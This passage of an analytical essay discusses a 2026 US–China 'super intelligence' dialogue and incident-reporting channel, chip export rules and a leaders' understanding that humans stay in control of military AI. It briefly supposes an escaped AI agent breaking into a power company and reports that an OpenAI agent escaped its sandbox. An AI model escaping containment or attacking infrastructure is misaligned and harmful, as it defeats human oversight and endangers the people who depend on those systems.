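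The effort began the weekend before Xi's visit to the White House in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. The Americans proposed a dialogue in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

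On September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended that day without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a list of outcomes that included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange of views was due by November. The two militaries were also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

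Beijing described the leaders' meeting in more general terms, saying that the two countries could continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI must stay under human control. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other.

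On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. After the meeting, CNA's analysis *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the rules among the threats to the two countries' détente.

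According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Bessent was more specific the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions.

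Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect this understanding. In the same interview, he called American laboratories' lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted China to cooperate on military AI and also to stay behind. Washington can want both, and rivals who distrust each other need an emergency channel more than friends do. But if governments behave at all like the Purdue students, that distrust will make anything they say through the channel less convincing.

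It is unclear how much of this is operating. Neither Bessent, in his interview, nor Xinhua, in its report, said that the dialogue had met or that the channel was open, although the deadline for the dialogue was less than two weeks away. The September announcements included a commitment to build a channel but no public rules for using it. The Shenzhen understanding is a statement of principle, like the one on nuclear weapons in 2024. Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the channel have no means of verification or enforcement.

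The two governments have described the channel as a line for reporting failures. If an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. But a government could make that call even if its laboratories had no safety measures, so the call wouldn't show that they were careful.

The channel could show more if the two governments used it to report accidents that the other side would never have discovered. Such a report would cause the sender some embarrassment, and a government that wanted to hide its companies' mistakes would be reluctant to send it. That same government would lose almost nothing by reporting an accident its rival had already noticed. If the report also included how quickly an alarm went off and what the engineers did next, it would give the rival some evidence about monitoring, though the rival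 would still have to take the details on trust.

A suitable case arose the same weekend Bessent proposed the channel, when OpenAI's agent escaped from its sandbox on Sunday. Washington could have notified Chinese officials days before the escape was in the news, and could have begun by describing the alarm that worked.
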